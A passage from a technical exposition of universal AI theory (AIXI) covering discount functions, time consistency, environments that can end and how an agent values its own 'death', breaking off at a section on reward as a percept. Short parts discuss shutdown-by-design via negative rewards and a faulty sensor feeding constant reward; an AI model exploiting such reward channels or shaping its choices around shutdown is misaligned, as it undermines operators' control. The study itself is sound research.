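In his 2007 article, Hutter writes that the choice of m may matter little as long as m is large and has a short description, such as 2^(2^16), or it may turn out to be a central problem for planning in any AI system. He suspects, without proof, that the infinite limit gives correct behaviour in "weakly separable" environments, his loose term for those that satisfy conditions such as forgetting their distant past. *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability* is more optimistic, and claims that a sufficiently large horizon, a sufficiently general prior or both remove most if not all problems of balancing exploration against exploitation.

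The two-button example supports this optimism, since a longer lifetime makes B worth trying at lower and lower weights, but the work example is a serious objection. Hutter imagines an agent that lives for about 2^32 cycles. If it plans for that lifetime, it works for about 65,500 cycles and then takes a very long holiday. If it plans for 2^(2^16) cycles, it intends to work for about 2^32768 cycles, and its operators will switch it off long before the holiday starts. A huge m is safe only if the environment doesn't reward postponement on that scale.

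Later work mostly avoids choosing a lifetime by giving each cycle t a weight γ_t and requiring the weights to have a finite sum. Hutter already made this change in the second version of his 2002 theorem. Legg also uses such weights, as do Leike and Hutter, who keep the fixed lifetime as a special case with weight 1 up to cycle m and 0 afterwards. An optimal policy then exists even without a last cycle. With weights of 0.99^t, for example, the best time to collect the reward of 1 − 1/t is cycle 10 or cycle 11, which tie. This time depends on the number 0.99, which someone still has to choose.

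## Discounted rewards and plans that stay consistent over time

A discount gives the reward of cycle t a weight γ_t ≥ 0, and the weights must have a finite sum. The weight that remains from cycle t on is Γ_t = γ_t + γ_(t+1) + … The value of a policy is then

V^π_ν(h_<t) = (1/Γ_t) · expected (γ_t r_t + γ_(t+1) r_(t+1) + …).

Dividing by Γ_t makes the value a weighted average of future rewards, so it stays between 0 and 1 if every reward does. The division doesn't change which policy is best, but it measures late mistakes relative to the weight that remains. With weights of 0.99^t, a policy that acts perfectly for 459 cycles and terribly afterwards loses at most 1 percent of the total weight when judged from cycle 1, but may lose all the remaining weight when judged from cycle 460.

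### Why a finite sum secures an optimal policy

Suppose the sets of actions and percepts are finite and rewards lie between 0 and 1. Two policies that agree in the first n cycles can then differ in total discounted reward by at most Γ_(n+1), which shrinks to zero as n grows.

Some sequence of deterministic policies has values that approach the highest attainable value. There are finitely many ways to act in cycle 1, so infinitely many policies in the sequence share the same first action. Infinitely many of these also agree on what to do in cycle 2 after every history, and so on. The shared choices form one policy. It agrees with policies of nearly the highest value for as many cycles as we like, so it attains the highest value itself.

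Lattimore and Hutter prove this with a more general topological argument. Without a discount, the last step fails for the one-time payment of 1 − 1/t, because nearly all of the possible reward can remain to be earned after any number of cycles.

### The effective horizon

A discounting agent has no last cycle, but rewards far enough ahead hardly affect its choices. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* defines the effective horizon as the smallest number of cycles h for which Γ_(t+h)/Γ_t ≤ ε, where ε is a chosen fraction. With ε = 1/2, the effective horizon is the shortest run of cycles, starting at t, that holds at least half the remaining discount weight.

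For geometric discounting, γ_t = γ^t and Γ_t = γ^t/(1 − γ), so Γ_(t+h)/Γ_t = γ^h. With γ = 0.99, half the weight lies in the next 69 cycles and 99 percent in the next 459, regardless of the agent's age. *Universal Intelligence* uses a slightly different measure of the horizon, 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 cycles here. If the discount represents a 1 percent risk of death in each cycle, one of the justifications that Lattimore and Hutter mention, this is the agent's expected lifetime.

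*Universal Intelligence* argues that a constant horizon is unsuitable for a universal agent. A horizon of 5 is enough for tic-tac-toe but not for chess, and for any horizon there is some task that needs a longer one. Power discounting, with γ_t = t^(−β) and β > 1, avoids a constant horizon. The closely related quadratic discount, γ_t = 1/(t(t + 1)), is the simplest to calculate because the remaining weight Γ_t is exactly 1/t. Half of that weight lies in the next t cycles, so the horizon equals the agent's age.

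| Discount | γ_t | Half-weight horizon in cycle 10 | In cycle 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed lifetime of 2,000 | 1 up to cycle 2,000, then 0 | 996 | 501 |
| Geometric | 0.99^t | 69 | 69 |
| Quadratic | 1/(t(t + 1)) | 10 | 1,000 |
| Near-harmonic | 1/(t · ln² t), from cycle 2 | about 100 | about 1,000,000 |

Hutter advocated quadratic discounting in 2006, partly because it doesn't require choosing a time scale in advance. He also finds it plausible as a description of people, who at age k seldom plan more than about k years ahead. But the exponent β still has to be chosen, and it has a large effect on the horizon. With β = 1.1, the half-weight horizon is about 1,000 times the agent's age.

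A growing horizon also changes how an agent explores. In the two-button example, where A pays 0.6 and B either 1 or 0, a geometric discounter with γ = 0.99 never tries B if the good version of B has a weight of only 0.01. Under the quadratic discount, trying B for the first time in cycle t changes the total discounted reward by

0.4 · 0.01 · Γ_(t+1) − 0.59 · γ_t = (0.004t − 0.59)/(t(t + 1)).

This is positive from cycle 148 on and reaches its maximum in both cycle 295 and cycle 296. The agent therefore plans in cycle 1 to press A for nearly 300 cycles and then test B, and it keeps to that plan. By then, one poor cycle carries little weight compared with all the later cycles in which the test could raise the reward. This fits Hutter's general result that quadratic discounting gives self-optimizing policies for bandits and ergodic Markov decision processes.

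### Hutter's universal discount

Hutter thought power discounting was probably sufficient in practice, but he was uncomfortable limiting the agent's foresight from the outset. He favoured a "universal discount" instead, γ_t = 2^(−K(t)), where K(t) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the number t. These weights sum to at most 1, for the same reason that the weights of programs do.

Most cycles get a weight of no more than about 1/t, but cycles with short descriptions get far more. The number 1,024 takes about 17 bits to encode, so cycle 2^1024 has a weight of at least 2^(−17−c), where c is the length in bits of an instruction to raise 2 to a power. A typical cycle near 2^100 comes much earlier but has a weight of only about 2^(−100). More generally, for any computable function f, describing f(t) takes at most a constant number of bits more than describing t, so the weight of cycle f(t) is at least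 a fixed fraction of the weight of cycle t, however fast f grows. According to Hutter, the effective horizon grows faster than any computable function, and no other discount with a finite, lower semicomputable reward sum has a larger horizon.

He favours it because it can imitate shorter-sighted discounts. He treats the discount as a cap on rewards, so the reward in cycle t can be anything from 0 to 2^(−K(t)), and the agent adds up the rewards it receives. To get an agent with the geometric discount 0.99^t, one can restrict rewards to between 0 and c · 0.99^t, with a constant c small enough to keep every reward under the cap. Such a constant exists because 0.99^t falls much faster than 2^(−K(t)) can. An agent that knows its environment will then rank policies exactly as a geometric discounter would, but AIXI would first have to learn that its rewards shrink in this way.

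The reverse imitation would require unbounded rewards. To make a geometric discounter with γ = 0.99 behave as if its weights were 1/t², the environment would have to give rewards of up to 0.99^(−t)/t² in cycle t, which exceeds 10^35 by cycle 10,000 and keeps growing.

The universal discount has two drawbacks. First, its weights vary sharply between nearby cycles, so the agent would value a reward in cycle 2^1000 much more than the same reward a few cycles earlier or later, in a cycle without a short description. Second, the weights are incomputable because K is. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* assumes a computable discount throughout, so its results on how close an agent is to being computable don't apply to agents that use the universal discount.

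### Calendar time and delay

All the discounts so far weight a reward by the cycle in which it arrives. The reward of cycle 7 has weight γ_7 whether the agent considers it in cycle 1 or cycle 5. The weight can instead depend on the delay, as is common in economics. The delay is 6 cycles in the first case and 2 in the second.

Suppose an agent weights each reward by 1/(1 + delay), which is known as hyperbolic discounting, and can take either a reward of 0.6 in cycle 5 or a reward of 0.9 in cycle 7.

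| Judged in cycle | Taking 0.6 in cycle 5 | Waiting for 0.9 in cycle 7 | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6/5 = 0.120 | 0.9/7 ≈ 0.129 | waiting |
| 2 | 0.6/4 = 0.150 | 0.9/6 = 0.150 | tie |
| 3 | 0.6/3 = 0.200 | 0.9/5 = 0.180 | taking |
| 5 | 0.6/1 = 0.600 | 0.9/3 = 0.300 | taking |

In cycle 1 the agent plans to wait, but in cycle 5 it takes the smaller reward. It has learned nothing in between that would justify the change. Lattimore and Hutter cite similar reversals in people, many of whom prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days but choose $100 today over $110 tomorrow.

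An agent with calendar weights never reverses its choice in this way. With weights of 0.99^t, it chooses to wait in every cycle, because 0.9 · 0.99² ≈ 0.88 is more than 0.6. With the quadratic discount, it takes the 0.6 whatever its age, because 0.6/30 = 0.020 is more than 0.9/56 ≈ 0.016. If the same two rewards were due in cycles 100 and 102, the quadratic discounter would wait. It becomes more patient as it gets older, but it already planned in cycle 1 to wait for the later of those two rewards.

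### Moving horizons

An agent that plans a fixed number of cycles ahead also discounts by delay, with weight 1 up to its horizon and 0 beyond. With a horizon of two cycles, it considers only the present cycle and the next. If it can collect the one-time payment in cycle t, it compares 1 − 1/t now with 1 − 1/(t + 1) in the next cycle, and waits for the larger amount. It makes the same choice in every later cycle, so it never collects the payment, although it always plans to collect it in the next cycle.

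Lengthening the horizon with age doesn't help either. An agent that in cycle t looks ahead to cycle 2t always plans to collect the payment in cycle 2t, so it never collects. The quadratic discounter collects 0.5 in cycle 2, because that is worth 1/6 · 1/2 = 1/12 to it, while waiting until cycle 3 is worth 1/12 · 2/3 = 1/18 and later cycles are worth still less. The two agents behave differently here, although Hutter suggested in 2000 that a horizon proportional to age behaves qualitatively like power discounting. In 2002 he warned that a last cycle which keeps moving, such as k² for an agent in cycle k, can lead to very poor performance.

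Game programs routinely search to a fixed depth, but Lattimore and Hutter note that serious inconsistency seems rare among them. They suggest that most strategic games don't reward postponement in this way.

### Which discounts are consistent

Lattimore and Hutter settled the general question in 2011, and a journal version followed in 2014 under the title *General time consistent discounting*. They let the agent use a different set of weights at every age. Write d_k(t) for the weight that an agent in cycle k gives to the reward of cycle t. The agent is time-consistent if, in every environment and after every history, the weights of all ages up to the present recommend the same action. Their theorem is that this holds exactly when, for each age k, there is a number α_k > 0 with

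d_k(t) = α_k · d_1(t) for all t ≥ k.

Plans stay consistent over time if the weights at each age k are α_k times the original ones. Every policy's value from cycle k on is then multiplied by α_k, so the ranking of policies and the best action stay the same.

For the other direction, suppose the weights are not a rescaling. Then for some age k there are two cycles t_1 < t_2, neither before cycle k, whose weights have a different ratio at age k than at age 1. Say that

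d_k(t_1)/d_k(t_2) > d_1(t_1)/d_1(t_2).

Consider an environment in which the agent chooses in cycle k between a reward r in cycle t_1 and a reward s in cycle t_2, and receives nothing else. Pick r and s so that s/r lies strictly between the two ratios. At age 1 the agent prefers s, because s · d_1(t_2) is more than r · d_1(t_1). At age k it prefers r. It has changed its mind, so it isn't time-consistent. If the inequality points the other way, the two preferences swap. A consistent agent must therefore keep all the ratios fixed, which makes its weights at age k a multiple of the original ones. (A weight of zero needs slightly different wording, since one can't divide by it, but the same choice between two rewards shows that it must stay zero.)

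In the hyperbolic example, the ratio of the weights for cycles 5 and 7 is 7/5 = 1.4 at age 1 and 3 at age 5. The ratio of the rewards, 0.9/0.6 = 1.5, lies between these two values.

The theorem implies a 1955 result by Strotz. If weights depend only on delay, d_k(t) = f(t − k), then consistency between ages 1 and 2 requires f(t − 2) = α_2 · f(t − 1) for every t ≥ 2. Each weight is then a fixed fraction of the one before, so geometric discounting is the only consistent discount that depends only on delay. Any sequence of weights tied to calendar time is also consistent, including one for a fixed lifetime.

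A small inconsistency does only limited harm. Lattimore and Hutter bound the agent's loss, judged by its original weights. Their bound is the sum of the differences between the weights it uses at successive ages, plus a term that compares its first weights with its last. Suppose an agent uses weights of 0.99^t but ignores everything 1,000 or more cycles ahead. Its weights at successive ages differ only at the edge of the horizon, and the bound is below 0.01, out of a possible total of 99. For the two-cycle horizon, each change of age adds a difference of 1, so the bound is not useful.

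### An agent that expects to change its mind

An inconsistent agent could take its future behaviour into account. In cycle 1 of the hyperbolic example, the agent values waiting at about 0.0086 more than taking the 0.6. If it knows that it will otherwise take the 0.6, it should be willing to give up as much as that difference in immediate reward for a device that forces it to wait.

Lattimore and Hutter formalize this as a game with one player for each cycle. The player for cycle k chooses only that cycle's action and judges the outcome by the weights d_k. A suitable policy is a subgame perfect equilibrium, which means that after any history, no player would gain by deviating alone. In a finite game, one can find such a policy by working backwards from the last player.

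In one example, the agent at age 1 gives cycles 1, 2 and 3 the weights 2, 1 and 2. At age 2, it gives cycles 2 and 3 the weights 3 and 1. The agent can stop in cycle 1 for a reward of 4, or continue, receive a reward of 1 and choose again.

| Plan | Rewards | Value at age 1 | Value of the rest at age 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| stop | 4, 0, 0 | 8 | – |
| continue, then quick | 1, 3, 0 | 5 | 9 |
| continue, then slow | 1, 1, 3 | 9 | 6 |

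An agent that trusts its own plans continues, expecting a value of 9, but then chooses the quick option and gets 5. The game-theoretic agent foresees this and stops, which gives it a value of 8.

If the quick option's reward in cycle 2 fell from 3 to 1, the agent would choose the slow option at age 2, and continuing would be worth 9. Lowering a reward would therefore make continuing more attractive. This can't happen in expectimax with one set of weights, because lowering a reward never raises a maximum. Lattimore and Hutter use a variant of this example to show that no choice of discount makes ordinary expectimax reproduce the game-theoretic policy.

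They prove that such a policy always exists under the conditions that guarantee an optimal policy for each age's weights, but there may be several. With a two-cycle horizon and the one-time payment, one policy collects in even cycles and another in odd cycles. If the agent starts in cycle 2, the first earns 1/2 and the second 2/3. Both are stable because each player that collects knows that the next one won't. The lack of a rule for choosing between such policies is, in their view, a further reason to use consistent discounts in the first place.

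### Discounted and average value

Hutter's 2006 paper, *General Discounting versus Average Reward*, compares the average reward over cycles 1 to m, as m grows, with the discounted value from cycle t onward, as t grows. Hutter proves that if the discount weights never increase and both quantities converge, they converge to the same number, whatever the rewards are.

How fast the horizon grows determines whether convergence of one quantity implies convergence of the other. If the horizon grows in proportion to age or faster, the discounted value converges whenever the average does. If it grows in proportion to age or more slowly, the average converges whenever the discounted value does. Under power discounting, the horizon grows in proportion to age, so either both converge or neither does. The following reward sequences show the differences.

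| Rewards | Average | Geometric, γ = 0.99 | Quadratic | Near-harmonic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 1, 0, … | 1/2 | alternates between 0.4975 and 0.5025 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| runs of 1s and 0s of length 1, 2, 3, 4, … | 1/2 | swings between nearly 0 and nearly 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| runs of length 1, 2, 4, 8, … | swings between 1/3 and 2/3 | swings between nearly 0 and nearly 1 | swings between 1/3 and 2/3 | 1/2 |

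In the second row, the runs eventually become much longer than 69 cycles, so the geometric discounter's value at the start of a run depends almost entirely on that run. The quadratic discounter's horizon grows faster than the runs, so it averages over more and more of them. The third row is the red ticket from the previous section, whose runs double in length. Only the near-harmonic discounter's horizon grows faster than these runs.

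The condition that weights never increase is necessary. If rewards alternate between 1 and 0 and all the weight falls on the cycles with reward 0, the discounted value is always 0 while the average is 1/2. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the universal discount, whose weights keep rising and falling.

The theorem also relates two measures of the same reward sequence, but it doesn't imply that maximizing one maximizes the other. In the one-time payment example, both converge to 0 for every policy, so the agent's reason to collect the payment comes from the discounted value in cycle 1.

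### Experiments and recent definitions

Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues (2017), in *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AImu Implementation*, added arbitrary discount functions to the software described in *AIXIjs*. They tested an approximate AIμ that samples parts of the expectimax tree. In the test environment, one action gives a reward of 4 immediately, while the other gives nothing until the agent has chosen it six times in a row, and then gives 1,000. Over 200 cycles, the total reward is 792 for always taking the small reward and 33,000 for always working towards the large one. The program checked for inconsistency over time by comparing each action with the plan from one cycle earlier.

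With geometric discounting, the agent took the small rewards for γ up to 0.4 and pursued the large ones for γ of 0.6 and above. At 0.5 it wavered between the two, which the paper attributes to errors in the sampled search. The program never detected a change of plan.

One experiment used hyperbolic weights 1/(1 + κ · delay), with κ ranging from 1 to 3. At κ = 1.8, the agent planned in every cycle to take the small reward once more and then start on the large one, but it never started on the large one, and all 200 of its actions counted as inconsistent. Its behaviour was consistent at every other value of κ tested.

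Under a power discount with β = 1.01, the agent took small rewards for about 100 cycles, then alternated between small rewards and the large one, and finally worked only for the large one. It earned 15,412 in total, again without any detected change of plan.

These patterns match the theory, but the parameter values don't match the printed formulas. Lamont and colleagues report that the agent was more far-sighted with a larger κ, whereas under the formula a larger κ should make it more short-sighted, as Lattimore and Hutter also state. Even at κ = 3, a reward of 1,000 after six cycles has a discounted value of about 53, which is more than ten undiscounted small rewards are worth. By the formula, the agent should therefore have chosen the large reward at every κ tested. The power discount has the same problem. In cycle 1, it values a reward of 1,000 in cycle 6 at about 164 and small rewards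 in all of the first seven cycles at a total of about 10, so the discount alone can't explain the hundred short-sighted cycles. The experiment illustrates procrastination and growing patience in a running agent, but its thresholds are not good evidence about the discount functions.

Recent theory mostly does not specify a particular discount. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* allows any non-negative calendar weights with a finite sum, so its agents' plans stay consistent over time. Its worked example uses γ_t = 2^(−t), which keeps the sums simple but puts half of the remaining weight on the current cycle.

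## Positive and negative rewards when an environment can end

Discounting keeps the sum of infinitely many rewards finite only if the rewards are bounded. Hutter assumes that every reward lies between 0 and some maximum r_max. Without a maximum, an expected reward can be infinite, as with the earlier action that gave a reward of 2^n with probability 1/2^n. The minimum of 0 looks more like a convention. Hutter treats 0 as negative feedback when the only rewards are 0 and 1, so a scale without negative numbers can still include punishment.

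A minimum reward of zero helps with approximation. A program that approximates AIXI finds more of the environments' probability the longer it runs, and if no reward is negative, each discovery can only add to the expected reward found so far. Leike and Hutter require non-negative rewards for their results on values. Katayama (2019), in *Computable Variants of AIXI which are More Powerful than AIXItl*, allows negative rewards, arguing that only AIXItl, a version of AIXI with limited program length and computing time, needs the restriction, and that it is easy to amend. Negative rewards cause no trouble in Katayama's own computable agents, because their candidate programs return a percept after every action. AIXI's mixture, however, includes programs that stop printing, so the position of zero on the reward scale affects what AIXI does.

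### Adding a constant to every reward

If an environment never ends, the probabilities of the next percepts add up to 1. Raising every reward by d then gives every policy d more in each cycle, and with a discount the total rises by d times the sum of the discount weights. All policies gain the same amount, so their ranking doesn't change. In the four-cycle shower, for example, always-hot had a value of 2.7 and the policy that sometimes chose cold had a value of 1.89. Lowering every reward by 1, so that warm water gives 0 and cold water gives −1, changes these values to −1.3 and −2.11, and the difference is still 0.81.

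Leike and Hutter allow this kind of rescaling only if the environment is a measure, that is, if it never loses probability. In an environment that can end, the agent collects the extra d only in the cycles that take place. Let s_t be the probability, under a given policy, that the environment still returns a percept in cycle t. The policy's total discounted reward changes to

V_new = V_old + d · (γ_1 s_1 + γ_2 s_2 + …).

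The bracket is the expected discounted number of cycles, which is smaller for a policy that risks an ending than for a safe one. Adding a positive constant to every reward therefore favours caution, and adding a negative constant favours risk. Multiplying every reward by a positive number still doesn't change how policies rank.

### The perilous environment

*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* has a simple example with two actions. Action 1 always gives a reward of 1. Action 2 gives a reward of 2, but with probability 1/2 the interaction ends before the agent receives it. The weights γ_t = 2^(−t) add up to 1.

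Always choosing action 1 has value 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1. An agent that always chooses action 2 receives the reward of cycle t only if the interaction has continued through t chances of ending, which has probability 2^(−t). Its value is 2 · (1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + …) = 2/3, so action 1, the safe action, is better.

The following calculation is an addition, since the paper doesn't shift these rewards. Subtracting 3 from both payments makes action 1 pay −2 and action 2 pay −1. The bracket in the formula above is 1 for always choosing action 1 and 1/3 for always choosing action 2, so the new values are 1 − 3 = −2 for action 1 and 2/3 − 3 · 1/3 = −1/3 for action 2. The agent now prefers the dangerous action, although the difference between the two payments hasn't changed.

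The preference can flip even if both rewards stay positive. Subtracting 0.5 makes the two policies equally good. Subtracting 0.75 leaves rewards of 0.25 and 1.25, with values of 0.25 and about 0.42. Requiring nonnegative rewards therefore doesn't determine how much risk the agent will take. That depends on how far the rewards are from zero, the reward the agent gets after the end. Adding 3 instead of subtracting it gives values of 4 and 5/3. With a large enough constant, an agent chooses almost entirely by how long it expects the interaction to last.

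### Ending as a state with reward zero

Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpret such an ending as the agent's death. A policy chooses actions from histories that end with a percept, so if no percept comes, the agent can never act again. They define the probability of death in cycle t as the semimeasure loss,

L_μ(h_<t a_t) = 1 − Σ over e_t of μ(e_t | h_<t a_t).

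In the perilous environment, the loss is 1/2 after action 2 and 0 after action 1.

Death could also mean entering a state that the agent can never leave and in which it receives the same percept for ever. Martin and colleagues prove that each policy has the same value under both definitions if that percept has reward 0. They construct a new environment μ′ by adding a death percept to μ and giving it the probability that μ loses in each cycle. Once the death percept appears, it repeats for ever. The probabilities in μ′ add up to 1, and the death percepts add nothing to the expected reward. An agent that plans with a semimeasure therefore acts as if death gave reward 0 for ever, even though nobody has specified a reward for death.

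This explains the flip in the perilous environment. Subtracting 3 from every reward in μ′, including the reward for death, makes always choosing action 2 worth 2/3 − 3 = −7/3. This is less than the −2 for action 1, so the agent still prefers action 1. Without an explicit death percept, the reward for death stays at 0 while the other rewards fall by 3.

Martin and colleagues derive two results for AIμ, which knows the environment. If rewards are non-negative and some action has positive value, AIμ never takes an action that is certain to end the interaction immediately. If all rewards are negative, it takes such an action whenever one is available. Death has value 0, so no outcome is worse than death when rewards range from 0 to 1, and none is better when they range from −1 to 0. In the HeavenHell environment, for instance, hell gives a reward of 0 forever, so it has the same value as death.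 If every reward drops by 1, heaven gives 0 forever and is no better than death.

The result for non-negative rewards applies only to certain death. If action 2 in the perilous environment gave a reward of 4 instead of 2, always choosing it would have a value of 4/3. AIμ would then always choose action 2, despite a 50% chance in every cycle that the environment ends.

### What a surviving agent believes

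AIXI has to estimate from experience the chance that its environment will end. Martin and colleagues show that in a computable environment that never ends, this estimate correctly goes to zero for the actions AIXI takes. The estimate also goes to zero in a computable environment that can end, if AIXI continues to survive.

This happens because the mixture also contains μ_norm, a safe version of the true environment μ. It divides the probabilities of the next percepts by their sum, so that they add up to 1 in every cycle. The safe version of the perilous environment gives a reward of 2 whenever the agent chooses action 2. Each cycle that the agent survives multiplies the odds of μ against μ_norm by 1 − L_μ, so surviving can never raise those odds. Only the ending would raise them, and the agent can't learn from it. Martin and colleagues call this an observation selection effect, because the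 agent only sees histories in which it has survived.

Suppose AIξ gives weight 0.7 to the perilous environment and 0.3 to its safe version. Always choosing action 2 is worth 0.7 · 2/3 + 0.3 · 2, or about 1.07, compared with 1 for always choosing action 1. The agent therefore chooses action 2 for as long as it survives.

| Cycles survived | Weight of the perilous environment | Estimated chance that the next cycle ends it |
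|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.27 |
| 5 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| 10 | 0.002 | 0.001 |

If the environment is perilous, the true chance is 0.5 in every row. Only about one agent in a thousand reaches the last row, and that agent is almost certain it is safe.

For AIXI, the proof uses the same kind of bound on total prediction error as before, with μ_norm in place of μ, so the estimated loss converges to zero along an endless history. This limit describes only an agent that survives forever, which has probability zero when the risk is 1/2 in every cycle. But the odds fall steadily with each cycle that the agent survives.

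The estimate need not go to zero for actions the agent avoids. In another example from the paper, one action is always safe and the other is like jumping off a cliff, which always kills the agent. If rewards are positive, AIXI never jumps, so its odds that the cliff is deadly never change, as with the lever it never pressed. AIXI becomes sure that it will survive by taking the safe action, but it may go on believing that a jump would kill it.

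Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest negative rewards as a safeguard. An agent with such rewards would destroy itself once it was capable enough, instead of improving itself further, and its designers would not have to specify or enforce a condition for this. Martin and colleagues admit that such an agent would itself be a safety risk and that giving it a relatively safe way to end itself is a significant design challenge. Their result on beliefs points to another difficulty. The proof that negative rewards lead to self-destruction applies to AIμ, which knows what would end the interaction. A learning agent never observes an ending, and every attempt it survives makes it less confident that the same method will work.

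### Three readings of the lost probability

In AIXI's mixture, the loss comes from programs that stop printing percepts. It is debatable whether this has anything to do with the agent's death. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* also considers treating the loss as a defect of the predictor or as ignorance about what comes next.

The best argument for the death reading is that it is the literal reading of each program. A program that prints ten percepts and then stops is a complete hypothesis about a world with ten cycles. If the hypothesis is true, there is no eleventh percept. The recursive form of expectimax fits this reading without change, since it counts only the rewards received before the end.

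But the mixture also loses probability for reasons unrelated to danger. Wood and colleagues' lower bound on the loss depends on how simple the number of elapsed cycles is. This bound is higher after 1,024 cycles than after most cycle counts of similar size, whatever the agent has been doing. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* reports no known strong argument that the loss tends to match a real chance of death.

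If the loss is a defect, normalization can remove it. When a percept arrives, the programs that printed nothing have failed to predict it. A predictor that had given their share of the probability to the other programs would have assigned the percept a higher probability. Solomonoff's normalization, the method behind μ_norm, redistributes the probability in this way. Adding a constant to all rewards then once again makes no difference.

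The choice of normalization is somewhat arbitrary, though. Solomonoff's method divides the lost probability in proportion to the remaining predictions, but *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* finds no canonical way to normalize. As an earlier section noted, there is also no program that can approximate the rescaled predictor from below. And if the environment really can end, normalizing removes that danger only from the agent's model. In the perilous environment, an agent that normalized would assign a value of 2 to always choosing action 2, but would earn 2/3 on average by doing so.

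On the third reading, a program that has stopped printing leaves a gap in the forecast that the agent has no basis for filling. The main attraction of this reading is that the agent doesn't have to assume that the environment ends or choose a particular way to share out the missing probability. A semimeasure ν then stands for a set of probability distributions, called its core, which contains every distribution that gives each event at least as much probability as ν does.

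### The Choquet integral as a worst case

An agent that plans with a set of distributions still needs a single number for each policy. The Choquet integral supplies one. For a non-negative payoff f, it is

∮ f dν = ∫ from 0 to ∞ of ν(f ≥ b) db.

It takes the probability that the payoff is at least b and adds this up over all levels b. For an ordinary probability distribution, this gives the usual expected value.

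Suppose the interaction lasts one cycle and the possible rewards are 0.2 and 1. The semimeasure gives probability 0.3 to the reward 0.2 and 0.5 to the reward 1, so probability 0.2 is missing. Every possible reward is at least 0.2, so ν(f ≥ b) is 1 for levels b up to 0.2, which contribute 0.2 to the integral. For levels between 0.2 and 1 it is 0.5, which contributes 0.5 · 0.8 = 0.4. The Choquet integral is therefore 0.6.

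Assigning all the missing probability to the worst reward gives the same number, since 0.5 · 1 + 0.5 · 0.2 = 0.6. Assigning it all to the reward 1 would give 0.76, and under the death reading, where the missing probability earns reward 0, the value is 0.56. More generally, for the semimeasures in question and any bounded payoff, the Choquet integral is the lowest expected value that any distribution in the core allows.

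The worst case depends on which rewards are possible. The perilous environment has only the rewards 1 and 2, so the worst continuation after the forecast breaks off pays 1 for ever. The value of always choosing action 2 is then

1/2 · (1 + 1/2) + 1/4 · (1 + 1/4) + 1/8 · (1 + 1/8) + … = 4/3.

*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* notes that this value is higher than the usual 2/3 but doesn't calculate it. The next table adds the other readings and also shows the results after subtracting 3 from every possible reward.

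| Reading | Always action 1 | Always action 2 | Action 1, after subtracting 3 | Action 2, after subtracting 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 1 | 2/3 | −2 | −1/3 |
| Defect, normalized | 1 | 2 | −2 | −1 |
| Ignorance, rewards 1 and 2 possible | 1 | 4/3 | −2 | −5/3 |
| Ignorance, reward 0 also possible | 1 | 2/3 | −2 | −7/3 |

Adding a constant to every possible reward changes the agent's preferred action only under the death reading. Normalization uses a proper probability distribution, and the worst case used for the ignorance reading is a minimum over such distributions, so in both cases the constant raises all values equally. But the ignorance reading has a similar weakness, because adding 0 to the list of possible rewards makes the agent switch from action 2 to action 1, even if no action ever gives a reward of 0.

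*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* proves that the Choquet integral equals the recursive value if the set of rewards is finite, contains no negative numbers and includes 0. The worst continuation then gives a reward of 0 at every step, as the death reading assumes. The usual agents, with rewards of 0 and 1, therefore act the same way under either reading.

When negative rewards are possible, the two values differ. If the possible rewards are −1, 0 and 1, the worst continuation gives −1 at every step, while death still gives 0. The recursive value also loses a computational advantage. When rewards are non-negative and include 0, a program can approximate the recursive value from below if it can approximate the probabilities of the histories from below. With negative rewards this is no longer true in general, because raising the estimate of a history's probability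 may lower the total. The paper notes that this advantage doesn't improve Leike and Hutter's result for nearly optimal agents, which requires only limit computability, but can help prove that AIXItl converges.

The paper acknowledges that ignorance alone doesn't require pessimism. An agent could also use the best case or some value in between, and the paper suggests looking for a philosophically justified normalization instead. If AIXI keeps surviving, the choice matters less and less for the actions it takes, because their estimated loss goes to zero. It still matters for the actions AIXI avoids, such as jumping off the cliff, and their values determine whether it keeps avoiding them.

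### Recursive and iterative value

Interpreting an environment's end as death relies on the recursive form of expectimax. Hutter's older definition for an infinite lifetime uses the unrolled form, which Leike and Hutter call iterative. This form leaves out rewards received before an early ending, as in the lever box with the program that stops printing.

Leike and Hutter show how much reward an agent can lose this way. In their example, one action gives a reward of 1 and then the environment ends. The other gives a small reward ε, and the environment continues forever without further reward. The recursive values of the two actions are in the ratio 1 to ε, so the agent should take the first. But the iterative value of the first action is 0, because no history that starts with it continues, so the agent takes the second for any positive ε.

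In the perilous environment, the iterative and recursive values already differ when the lifetime is two cycles. An agent that chooses action 2 twice survives both cycles with probability 1/4 and then has a discounted total reward of 2 · (1/2 + 1/4) = 1.5, so the iterative value is 1.5/4 = 0.375. The recursive value is 0.625, because it includes the reward from cycle 1 even if the interaction ends in cycle 2. As the lifetime grows, the iterative value of always choosing action 2 falls to 0.

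Under the iterative value, every history that ends is worth nothing. Leike and Hutter describe this as conditioning on surviving forever, but conditioning in the usual sense would also divide by the probability of survival. The two-cycle agent would then have a value of 1.5 and would seem to run no risk.

With negative rewards, the iterative value can lead an agent to choose a larger loss over a smaller one. Suppose one action gives a reward of −1 and ends the environment, and the other gives −ε, after which the environment continues with rewards of 0. The iterative value leaves out the −1 because the history doesn't continue, so the agent chooses the first action. The recursive agent chooses the second, which has the smaller loss.

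Leike and Hutter leave aside the philosophical question of whether an environment can really end. They favour the recursive form because it is easier to compute. With non-negative rewards, its sum can only grow as the calculation includes more cycles, whereas the iterative sum can also shrink when a history that seemed to continue turns out to end.

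## Reward as part of what the agent perceives

The reward r_t is a number in the percept e_t = (o_t, r_t), and AIXI maximizes the expected sum of these numbers, whatever produces them. The hotel guest received a reward of 1 for warm water, but a faulty sensor could report "warm, 1" in every cycle regardless of the temperature. The agent would then receive the same percepts as in a shower that was always warm. The two showers are therefore the same environment, and every policy has the same value in both.

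### Why the reward arrives with the percept

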